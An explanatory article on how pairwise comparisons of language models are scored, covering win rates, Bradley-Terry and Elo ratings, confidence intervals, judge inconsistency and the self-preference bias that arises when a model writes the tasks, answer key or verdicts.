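# Confounds and evaluator bias in pairwise comparisons of language models

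## How two models are compared and a win rate computed

In a pairwise comparison, two language models receive the same task and a judge decides which answer is better. The judge can be a person but is now often another language model. Developers and testing companies use this method for work that has no single correct answer, such as a memo, a travel article or a slide deck. A model's win rate is the percentage of comparisons it wins over many tasks, such as 60% or 94%.

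A win rate is how often one judge preferred one model's answers to another's on one set of tasks, which is not a measure of how much better the winner is. A 94% win rate may reflect a large difference in quality, or it may come from a confound, meaning some other difference between the two sides that could produce the same result, such as tasks that happen to suit one model or a judge that prefers that model's style.

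### One comparison, step by step

A task author, who may be a person, a team or a model, writes the task and often the scoring instructions. The two models being compared, called the contestants, answer the task separately. The organiser removes the models' names, labels the answers A and B, and gives both to the judge along with the task. One answer has to appear first. The judge then picks a winner or declares a tie.

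*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early example of a pairwise comparison. Two models had to answer a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then give three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model trained only to continue text, gave three examples that all amounted to a larger money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, chose Vicuna's answer, citing the repetitiveness of LLaMA's as one reason.

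The practice caught on because the standard tests of the time did not reflect people's preferences. They mostly asked for short answers that a program could check, and base models like LLaMA did about as well on them as chat models that people plainly preferred to use. Zheng and colleagues built two tests to measure that preference. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions written by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and roleplay. Chatbot Arena was a website where visitors put any question to two unnamed models, voted for the better reply and only then learned which models they were. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

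Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so the same paper tested whether a model could replace the voters. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This agreement was the main argument for using models as judges. The paper also documented several biases in its judges, including position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second.

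Organisers usually handle the order of the two answers in one of two ways. The more cautious method runs the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts differ, the result is a tie. The other method runs the judge only once per comparison, with the answers in random order, and relies on a large number of comparisons to average out the effect of order.

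### From verdicts to a rating

The win rate is the share of comparisons a contestant wins, usually with each tie counted as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

The way ties are counted can change a win rate considerably. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of responses in both orders, prefers model A consistently in 60 and model B consistently in 10, and changes its verdict with the order in the other 30. If those 30 are treated as ties and each counts as half a win, A's win rate is 75%. Dropping them raises it to 60 out of 70, or 86%.

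A win rate also depends on the opponent. Winning 80% of the time against weak models is a lesser feat than winning 55% against strong ones, and testing every possible pair gets costly quickly, since 20 models make 190 pairs. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns many pairwise results into one strength score per contestant. If contestant i has strength θi and contestant j has strength θj, then

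P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi))

Two contestants of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the stronger contestant's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The fitted strengths can then predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2. This assumes that a single number can describe each contestant's strength. A language model that wins at mathematics and loses at writing gets one blended score, which depends on how many tasks of each type the task author included.

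With only two contestants the formula adds nothing to the win rate. The fitted lead is just the logarithm of wins over losses.

Most leaderboards report these strengths as Elo ratings, which come from chess. Elo uses the same curve in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% expected win rate, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. Leading models are usually much closer together. On Arena, a site where the public still votes between unnamed models, the top-rated model in early September 2026 had 1507 points and the runner-up 1505, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of the weekly rankings. All of the top ten had at least 1492. The Elo formula predicts that the leader would beat the tenth-placed model about 52% of the time. A 94% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 478 points.

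### Who does the judging now

Many comparisons of written and office work now use language models as judges, though some still use human voters. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes three current tests in which a model judge chooses between two models' work.

| Test | What the judge compares | Judge for each pair |
|---|---|---|
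| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Files produced for 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, on analytical quality and on presentation | One model drawn from a panel of three: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Files produced for 220 tasks from 44 occupations | One model drawn from the same panel; always Gemini 3.8 Flash if the task includes audio or video |
| Code2Video-AA | Short videos that contestants write as code from 114 briefs, on five aspects such as composition and craft | Gemini 4 Argon |

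AA-Briefcase has the most weight of the three tests, at 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, a composite score for language models. Its rating combines pairwise comparisons with a separate set of pass/fail checks, which are converted into artificial head-to-head matches. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GDPval-AA from the index in version 5, on 27 October, but it continues as a separate test. The company's *AI Model Evaluations* list also includes AA-3D, a test of interactive 3D scenes with ratings from blind pairwise votes, but the entry does not specify whether people or models cast them.

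AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA use a panel of three judges, but the software draws only one of them for each comparison, so the panel adds variety only across many comparisons. In Harvey LAB-AA, the company's legal test, all three judges grade every criterion, but they grade one model's work at a time rather than comparing pairs.

Artificial Analysis says it uses a panel of judges for AA-Briefcase with the aim of "reducing bias toward submissions from the same model or model family". A judge might favour its own answers or those of related models. Using models from three developers should at least stop one developer's judge from deciding the results alone, but whether it removes the favouritism is an empirical question.

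In version 4.0 of the index, GDPval-AA had a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. It switched to three judges on 15 June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Code2Video-AA still has one judge, and its rules disclose that this judge is also one of the rated models.

Once GDPval-AA has rough scores for the models, it mostly pairs those with similar ratings, because a close match provides more information than a lopsided one. A model's raw win rate therefore moves towards 50% regardless of its strength, and only the fitted rating is worth reading. The zero point of the ratings is arbitrary, since the formula determines only the differences between models. GDPval-AA assigns 1600 points to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and rates the others relative to it. The leader's 1866 points on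 Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page thus mean a 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to these judges. The score has no meaning on another leaderboard.

### Random error and bias

A win rate can be wrong in two ways, and more data helps with only one of them.

Random error comes from chance in which tasks were chosen, how each model happened to answer, and how the judge decided close calls. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If two models are equally good and the judge is fair, the win rate will typically miss 50% by about 7 percentage points over 50 independent comparisons and by about 0.7 points over 5,000.

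Bias is error in a consistent direction. Suppose the two contestants are still equally good, but the judge favors A enough to choose it in 60% of comparisons. After 50 comparisons, the result is 60%, give or take 7 points. After 5,000, it is 60%, give or take 0.7 points. The extra comparisons make the result look more certain, but it is still about 10 points above the correct win rate of 50%.

Good design can sometimes make a bias less harmful, and random ordering is the standard example. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. If model A's answer always comes first, A wins every comparison. If the order is random, A and B each win about half, even if one is much better. The judge is still useless, but it no longer favours either model. Random ordering does not remove a bias toward A's prose style, because A's answers have that style in either position.

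AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA fit their ratings with Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that adds a term for the quality of the annotator, here the judge. That term allows for a judge who sometimes gets the order wrong, but it assumes the mistakes are equally likely to hurt either language model, so it cannot detect a judge whose mistakes all help the same one.

A rating's margin of error does not account for bias either, and it may leave out some of the random error. In Code2Video-AA, the margins reflect the sampling of comparisons but not the variation between briefs or between repeated runs. Artificial Analysis bases its video-generation rankings on human votes, and its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says the margins may be slightly too narrow if votes from the same person or on the same prompt are correlated.

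### An invented case: 47 wins out of 50

Suppose a company compares its own system A with a rival, system B, on 50 tasks. A wins 47 and B wins 3, so A's win rate is 94%. A helped write the tasks. The judge is a related model from the same developer, and no human looked at the answers.

Four things could have contributed to this result. A may be much better than B. The tasks may favour A, since a test written with a system's help may unintentionally favour problems that system handles well. The judge may favour A because the two are related models or because A writes longer and tidier answers. Chance may also have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 50 tosses of a fair coin almost never give 47 heads.

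These sources can also combine. Perhaps A would have won 35 of 50 comparisons with tasks from an outside author and a judge unconnected to either system. The choice of tasks might then have added six wins and the judge another six, for a total of 47. The company could not tell from the total alone whether this had happened or A had earned all 47 wins on quality. To find out, it would have to change part of the set-up, such as the task author or the judge, or have people read the answers.

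## What a large effect size or a near-unanimous win rate measures

Suppose system A wins 47 of 50 comparisons with system B. Its win rate is 94% whether its winning answers were far better than B's or only slightly better, because the win rate measures how consistently the judge preferred A, not by how much.

The model with the higher win rate can even have the lower average score. Suppose the judge also scored every answer out of ten, and A scored 0.2 points higher than B on 47 tasks and 5 points lower on the other three. A wins 94% of the comparisons, but its average is about 0.1 points below B's. If the three losses were legal memos that cited invented cases, a law firm would do better to choose B.

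### From an effect size to a win rate

Some comparisons report an effect size, which is meant to show how large a difference is. The best-known measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their mean). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that these labels are arbitrary. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, put a typical effect in psychology at 0.4 and the height difference between men and women at 2.3.

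If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, d converts directly into a win rate. Let A's and B's scores have means μA and μB and the same standard deviation σ, and suppose the scores are independent of each other. The difference between a score of A's and a score of B's then has mean μA − μB and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

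P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d = 2, the win rate is Φ(1.41), or about 92%.

In a pairwise comparison, though, both models answer the same tasks, and a hard task tends to lower both scores. The scores are paired, so the effect size should use the difference between them on each task. This effect size, d_z, is the mean of those differences divided by their standard deviation, and the win rate is Φ(d_z). This formula has no √2 because the denominator of d_z is already the standard deviation of a difference.

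| Effect size | Win rate if the figure is d (independent scores) | Win rate if the figure is d_z (paired scores) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 79% |
| 1 | 76% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 98% | 99.9% |

A small gap can produce a large d_z. Suppose A averages 0.3 points more than B on a ten-point scale, and the differences on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then d_z = 0.3 / 0.15 = 2, and A wins about 98% of the time. A gap of 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives the same d_z and win rate, although the gap is ten times as large.

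The two effect sizes can also disagree widely about the same data. Suppose that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. Then d is only 0.3. If someone drew one of A's answers and one of B's from different tasks at random, A's would have the higher score about 58% of the time, against 98% on the same task. Lakens gives the formula that connects the two:

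S_diff = √(SD_A² + SD_B² − 2 × r × SD_A × SD_B)

S_diff is the standard deviation of the differences and r is the correlation between the two systems' scores. In the example, r has to be about 0.99, which is extreme. With r = 0.5 and the same 0.3-point gap, S_diff is 1, d_z falls to 0.3 and A wins 62% of the time.

To interpret a reported "d = 2", a reader therefore needs to know which standard deviation is in the denominator. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure, the average change relative to how much the change varies. This makes it useful for judging how dependable a difference is. The gap in the original units is more informative about the size of the difference, provided someone can explain what 0.3 points on that scale looks like in an actual answer.

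### How averaging raises an effect size

Averages vary less than single scores, so averaging over several judges or runs before calculating d_z shrinks the standard deviation in its denominator but leaves the mean difference unchanged.

If the differences between single gradings have a standard deviation of 1, all of it random grading noise, the same 0.3-point gap gives a d_z of 0.3, and A wins 62% of the time. Averaging 25 independent gradings of each answer reduces the standard deviation to 1/√25 = 0.2, which raises d_z to 1.5 and the win rate to 93%. With 100 gradings, d_z is 3 and A wins 99.9% of the time. A is still 0.3 points better, because the answers have not changed.

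Averaging can inflate the effect size only up to a limit if some of the variation between tasks is real, because B may actually be better on some tasks. If grading noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 and real variation between tasks has a standard deviation of 0.6, a mean difference of 0.3 again gives a d_z of 0.3 with single gradings. Averaging more gradings can raise d_z to at most 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, or a 69% win rate. Averaging also raises d_z less when judges make the same mistakes than when their errors are independent.

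Brysbaert and Stevens demonstrated the effect with a large psychology experiment in which 1,020 people decided whether strings of letters were English words. People responded about 16 milliseconds faster when a related string flashed just beforehand. Individual response times varied so much that this difference came to a d of only 0.09. When Brysbaert and Stevens averaged each person's times over 20 words, d was 0.19, and over all 420 words it was 0.87. When they instead averaged each word's times over all the participants, d was 1.24. By the conventional labels, the same 16-millisecond difference went from less than small to large.

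Averaging is a legitimate way to reduce noise. A 93% win rate based on 25 gradings is a fair estimate of how often the average of 25 gradings would favour A, but a poor estimate of how often one reader would notice a difference between one pair of answers.

### The interval around 47 wins out of 50

The number of comparisons is another source of doubt. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula for a proportion p from n comparisons is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 47 wins out of 50, it gives 87% to 101%, although a win rate cannot exceed 100%. For 50 out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 50 comparisons are enough to determine the true win rate exactly.

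Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small tests for which they knew the model's true accuracy, then checked how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

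(p + z²/2n ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) / n)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The extra terms pull the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep both ends between 0 and 100%. For 47 wins out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 98%. For 50 out of 50 it runs from about 93% to 100%, so even a perfect record is compatible with losing one comparison in 14.

The first interval is wider than it looks, because an 84% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 285 points on the Elo scale and a 98% win rate to about 670.

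Fifty independent comparisons are still plenty to establish which side the judge prefers when the preference is this strong. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated that, for an 80% chance of detecting a preference, a test needs 23 decisive comparisons if the true win rate is 75% and 617 if it is 55%.

### Fifty verdicts from ten tasks

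All these intervals assume 50 independent verdicts. Suppose the company actually wrote ten tasks and ran each one five times. A task that suits A on the first run will probably suit it on the other four, so the later runs add less information than new tasks would. The effective sample size is the number of independent verdicts that would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

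Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. If m is 5 and ρ is 0.6, the 50 verdicts carry as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 15, independent ones. With that sample size, the Wilson interval for a 94% win rate widens to about 71% to 99%.

More runs per task would barely help. Doubling them to ten raises the effective sample size only from 14.7 to 15.6, and no number of runs can raise it above 10 / 0.6, or about 17. To increase it further, the company would have to write more tasks.

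Tasks can also be related without being identical. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, discusses reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one of them, DROP, accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error (the typical size of the random error), which is equivalent to losing about eight of every nine questions. Similarly, the 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase, an office-work test, come from only four simulated projects. If verdicts within a project had a correlation of just 0.1, the test would carry about as much information as 29 independent tasks.

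For repeated runs, Miller recommends averaging the scores on each question first, then calculating the error from the variation between questions. In one worked example, with questions evenly spread from very easy to very hard, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it six times reduces it by five ninths. Unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

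An interval based on ten tasks is still only approximate after such a correction. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals computed with the standard adjustment for grouped questions also did not have their stated coverage when the test was small.

### When one side wins every comparison

A perfect record causes a different problem for the Bradley-Terry model, which is fitted by finding the strengths that make the verdicts most probable. Suppose A beats B in all 50 comparisons. If A leads B by 3, the probability of that record is about 9%. A lead of 5 raises it to 71%, and a lead of 10 raises it to 99.8%. A larger lead always fits better, so the estimated lead is infinite.

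Some scores on a leaderboard can be infinite even if every contestant has lost at least once. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the general condition for finite scores, which dates from 1957: for every way of dividing the contestants into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If the five strongest models lose only to each other, the data put no upper limit on how far they are above the rest.

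The usual remedy is regularisation, which means adding a mild assumption that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a version that has the same effect as giving every contestant two imaginary games, one won and one lost. An unbeaten contestant then has a loss, so the calculation gives it a finite score.

The score is finite, but its size depends largely on the assumption about the imaginary games. If the imaginary opponent has average strength and A wins all 50 real games against B, A's lead is about 720 Elo points. Giving the imaginary games a tenth of the weight raises the lead to about 1,090 points, even though the verdicts are the same. The exact lead therefore means little when a model has won all or nearly all of its games.

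### How steady one judge's verdicts are

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judge the same pairs 50 times. Each pair consisted of an answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o to one of 29 tasks, which covered ten categories, including coding, ethics and roleplay. The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

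On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same task. For each judge, this rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks. It reached 56% on one reasoning task, and a rate above 50% is possible because a judge could also declare a tie. On more than half of the 29 tasks, however, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict at least 47 times out of 50.

The separate scores were much closer than such verdicts might suggest. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yagubyan concludes that asking for a winner can turn a weak or non-existent preference into a definite verdict. The scores may instead have been too crude. The answers averaged about 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten, which left little room to express a difference that might be obvious side by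 side. Either way, a judge that repeatedly picks the same winner may be responding to a small difference.

Repeating a comparison and turning off the deliberate randomness in the judges' output both make verdicts more consistent, but the majority verdict can still be wrong. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 about 87% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 repeats matched it 95% of the time. With the deliberate randomness off, flips fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

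The 13.6% figure should not be applied to every judge. Both models came from one provider, and both are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The answers were closely matched on purpose, which makes flips more likely. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so some flips may be due to order rather than chance. GPT-4o-mini was also judging its own answers.

Randomly flipped verdicts push a win rate towards 50%, so they alone could not have produced A's 94%. If A deserved to win every comparison but 13.6% of the verdicts went to B by mistake, A would win about 86%. A near-unanimous result therefore suggests that the judge consistently preferred one model on these tasks, whatever the reason.

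Flips also affect a final ranking less than one would expect from their number. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six model judges compared school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand, seeing every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice in 66% of the most closely matched quarter of pairs and in 96% of the most unequal quarter. The small model Gemma-3-4B kept its choice in only 22% of all pairs, yet its overall ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its choice in 78%. Misjudging two nearly equal texts distorts a ranking much less than misjudging two very unequal ones. However, the texts were not model answers, and leading language models are often nearly equal, so the finding may not carry over to ranking them.

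### How the choice of opponent changes a win rate

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's 94% win rate against B would fall to about 85% against a rival whose strength was 1 higher than B's, and to about 68% against one whose strength was 2 higher. A company can therefore raise its reported win rate just by choosing a weaker opponent.

That calculation assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three models compared were far apart in strength and about 8% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge,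 preferences were non-transitive on above 20% of instructions in both cases.

Over the whole benchmark these cases mostly cancelled out, and no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. Discrepancies like this are enough to change the order of closely matched models. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

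Outright cycles also appear to be rare with some newer judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports them in at most 1.7% of the sets of three for which the judge had a settled preference on every pair. Brocai and Becker found none. Most of the transitivity violations they recorded involved ties, as when a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C.

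The opponent's strength is the bigger practical problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent and collecting about 866,000 verdicts from five judges. The strongest and weakest models made the worst opponents. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those verdicts didn't help rank the other 21. The researchers also compared the resulting rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst opponent than with the best, depending on the judge.

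A 94% win rate against B has the same weakness. If the company improves A and the new version wins 48 times out of 50, the test can hardly show whether the new version is better, because B was already losing nearly every comparison. A stronger opponent would make a difference easier to detect. For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing them directly with each other rather than against a fixed opponent.

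### Why very large effects tend to shrink

In other fields, very large effects often become smaller when researchers repeat the study. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, the most extensive count, covers about 85,000 treatment comparisons from Cochrane medical reviews. In roughly one in ten, the first published trial had found a very large effect, meaning that the treatment changed the odds of an outcome by a factor of five or more. Once the reviewers included other trials, 90% of those effects shrank, and the median factor (the odds ratio) fell from 11.88 to 4.20. That is still a large effect, so the first trials often got the direction right even though they overestimated the size.

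Noise and selection together cause this. Any measured effect is partly real and partly luck. Selecting the most striking results also selects the luckiest ones, and the luck does not carry over to the next study. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is worst in small studies, where luck has more influence, and most of the very large medical effects came from small trials. *Big data approaches to decomposing heterogeneity across the autism spectrum* describes simulations in which a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations looked several times as large, on average, in the small studies that reached statistical significance.

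A company can create the same problem without intending to. Suppose it tests 20 versions of its system on 50 tasks each, and every version has a true win rate of 80%. The best of the 20 will typically win about 45 out of 50, so a report on that version alone would give a win rate of about 90%. On a fresh set of 50 tasks, the same version would probably win around 80%.

How much an effect shrinks when a study is repeated varies widely between fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that decline was to be expected because the project repeated only positive results. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, by contrast, found no sign of inflated effects in its sample. These figures can't be used to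 predict how far a language model's win rate would fall. A company that plans one test in advance and publishes the result whatever it is has much less reason to expect a drop than one that publishes the best of 20.

Repeating a comparison shows whether the result was luck, but it can reveal bias only if the new test changes the source of the bias. Thousands of new tasks from the same author, graded by the same judge, would only narrow the interval around a biased win rate. A large effect size can also come from bias. If a judge adds about 0.3 points to A's answers because of their style, two equally good systems can show a d_z of 2 and a 98% win rate, and averaging more gradings from that judge would only increase d_z.

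## How the author of the tasks can decide the winner

The task author decides what a test asks, how the questions are worded and often what counts as a good answer. If the author is also one of the models being compared, or the company that developed one, any of these decisions can favour that model, even when nobody intends it and the judge is fair.

### How authorship becomes an advantage

In the invented case of 47 wins out of 50, system A helped write the tasks. Suppose the company asked it for 50 realistic legal tasks. A would probably propose the kinds of legal work most common in its training data, which are likely to be the kinds it does best. If A is good at contracts and poor at tax, a list full of contract tasks helps it.

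A would also phrase the tasks in its own way, and a model may misread fewer questions when the phrasing resembles its own.

The advantage can be much larger if A writes the reference answers or the rubric, the list of points on which the judge marks an answer. When A takes the test, it will tend to make the same points in the same style and repeat the same mistakes. Suppose A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right, their errors are unrelated, and they never give the same wrong answer. If A writes the answer key and then gives the same answers in the test, it scores 100%, while B scores about 64% because it matches the key only where both are right.

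A developer can also tune a system to its test without training it on the questions. If the developer runs the same test after every change and keeps only the changes that raise the score, the system will gradually get better at the test than at the work the test represents.

The author may even write tasks that require the feature that one system adds. Suppose A and B are the same language model, except that A has an extra step that checks citations. If all 50 tasks require a memo with verified citations, A may well win 47 of them. That would be a fair test of the citation checker, but it would not show that A writes better memos in general. Because the author can make every task depend on the feature, this method can produce almost any win rate.

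### When a model writes the answer key

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured three of these effects separately: subject matter, wording and mistakes in the answer key. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. The models then took each other's tests, along with established tests written by people. All the tests had answer keys, so no judge was involved.

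Some tests were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. They defined self-bias as the change in this ratio between two tests:

self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own test − relative accuracy on the human-written test

If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative accuracy is 1.1. If it matches the average on the human-written test, its relative accuracy there is 1.0, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.1. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3 percentage points of accuracy when the reference average is 60%.

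To find the sources, the researchers let each model supply only one part of the test.

| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the subject matter of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the answer key to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

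The answer key had by far the largest effect. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, and their exact shares are uncertain. The subject-matter condition called for human annotators, but hiring people for every version was impractical, so another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, replaced them.

The human-written tests were also an imperfect baseline. Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the model-written tests, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that these models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, which raised their scores on those tests. This contamination makes self-bias look too small for the affected models and too large for the others.

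A comparison of legal memos has no answer key, but a reference answer or rubric plays a similar role. If model A wrote the reference memo and left out a deadline, the judge may mark B down for including it. Even when the criteria are precise, a model judge may apply them more leniently to its own answers. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), this leniency shifted scores on HealthBench, a medical test, by up to 10 points.

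The SILENCER method reduces self-bias by using several models as authors. They pool their lists of topics before writing, rephrase one another's questions, and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The method then merges the tests, giving more weight to authors whose tests produce results similar to the merged test's. Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' results on the generated tests and on the human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

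Most of the improvement came from merging the tests. With one of the question-writing methods, self-bias in mathematics started at 0.121. Pooling topics, rephrasing questions and revising answer keys reduced it only to 0.100, but merging the tests with equal weights then reduced it to 0.022. Revising the answer keys had a small effect, perhaps because it raised the share of correct answers in them only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

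Merging tasks from several authors reduces bias because each author's bias favours a different contestant. It helps less if only one contestant is among the authors. If A writes a third of the tasks and two outside models write the rest, A keeps its advantage on a third of the test and B has no advantage to offset it. The number of authors matters more than the number of questions. With equal weights, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three authors to 0.008 with seven, but quadrupling the number of questions left it unchanged.

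### When the same model also marks the answers

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal et al., 2025) examines models that both write a test and judge the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language direction, such as Bemba to English. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote the text scored each translation from 1 to 6. The researchers used these scores to rank the translations of each text, so the judges never compared two translations side by side.

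The main results come from translating Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish into English. This table shows each contestant's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Contestant | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first in its own test. Claude came last in the other two.

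The researchers measured self-bias by comparing a model's own ranking of itself with the average of its peers' rankings:

self-bias = rank the model gives itself − mean rank its peers give it

Claude's self-bias was 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55. A negative figure means the model ranks itself better than its peers do. Gemini's self-bias was −0.26 and GPT-4.1's was −0.29. Self-bias was also negative for every model in each individual language, except for Gemini on Kurdish, where it was almost zero.

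A shift of 0.55 is large when there are only three places. The averages suggest that tied models shared the better rank. If so, each rival outscored Claude on roughly a third of the texts in the other models' tests, but on only about 6% of those in Claude's own. B also beat A only 6% of the time in the invented case, although many of Claude's other results were ties rather than wins.

In an additional test on Chinese-to-English translation, each model still put itself first, although all the translations were nearly perfect. GPT-4.1 put itself first with an average of 5.987 out of 6, against 5.986 for Claude.

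### How much comes from writing and how much from judging

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of writing alone by replacing the model judges with MetricX-QE, a program that scores translations and is unrelated to the three models being compared. They measured the effect of judging alone by keeping the model judges but using texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
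|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models had a significantly larger self-bias when they both wrote the texts and judged than when they only wrote the texts. The researchers conclude that the two biases compound. The table clearly supports this only for Claude, since Gemini and GPT-4.1 had a smaller self-bias when they did both than when they only judged. The texts differed between conditions, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the figures are better evidence that judging adds to the bias from writing than that writing adds to the bias from judging.

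The original instructions asked the author for a reference translation with each text. Xu and colleagues suspected that this encouraged a model to avoid sentences it could not translate, so they also asked for the text alone. The texts written with references did get better translations. On MetricX, where lower is better, Gemini's score on Bemba was 2.7 with references and 8.5 without. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4.1 (4.8 against 5.3) and Claude (3.9 against 4.1).

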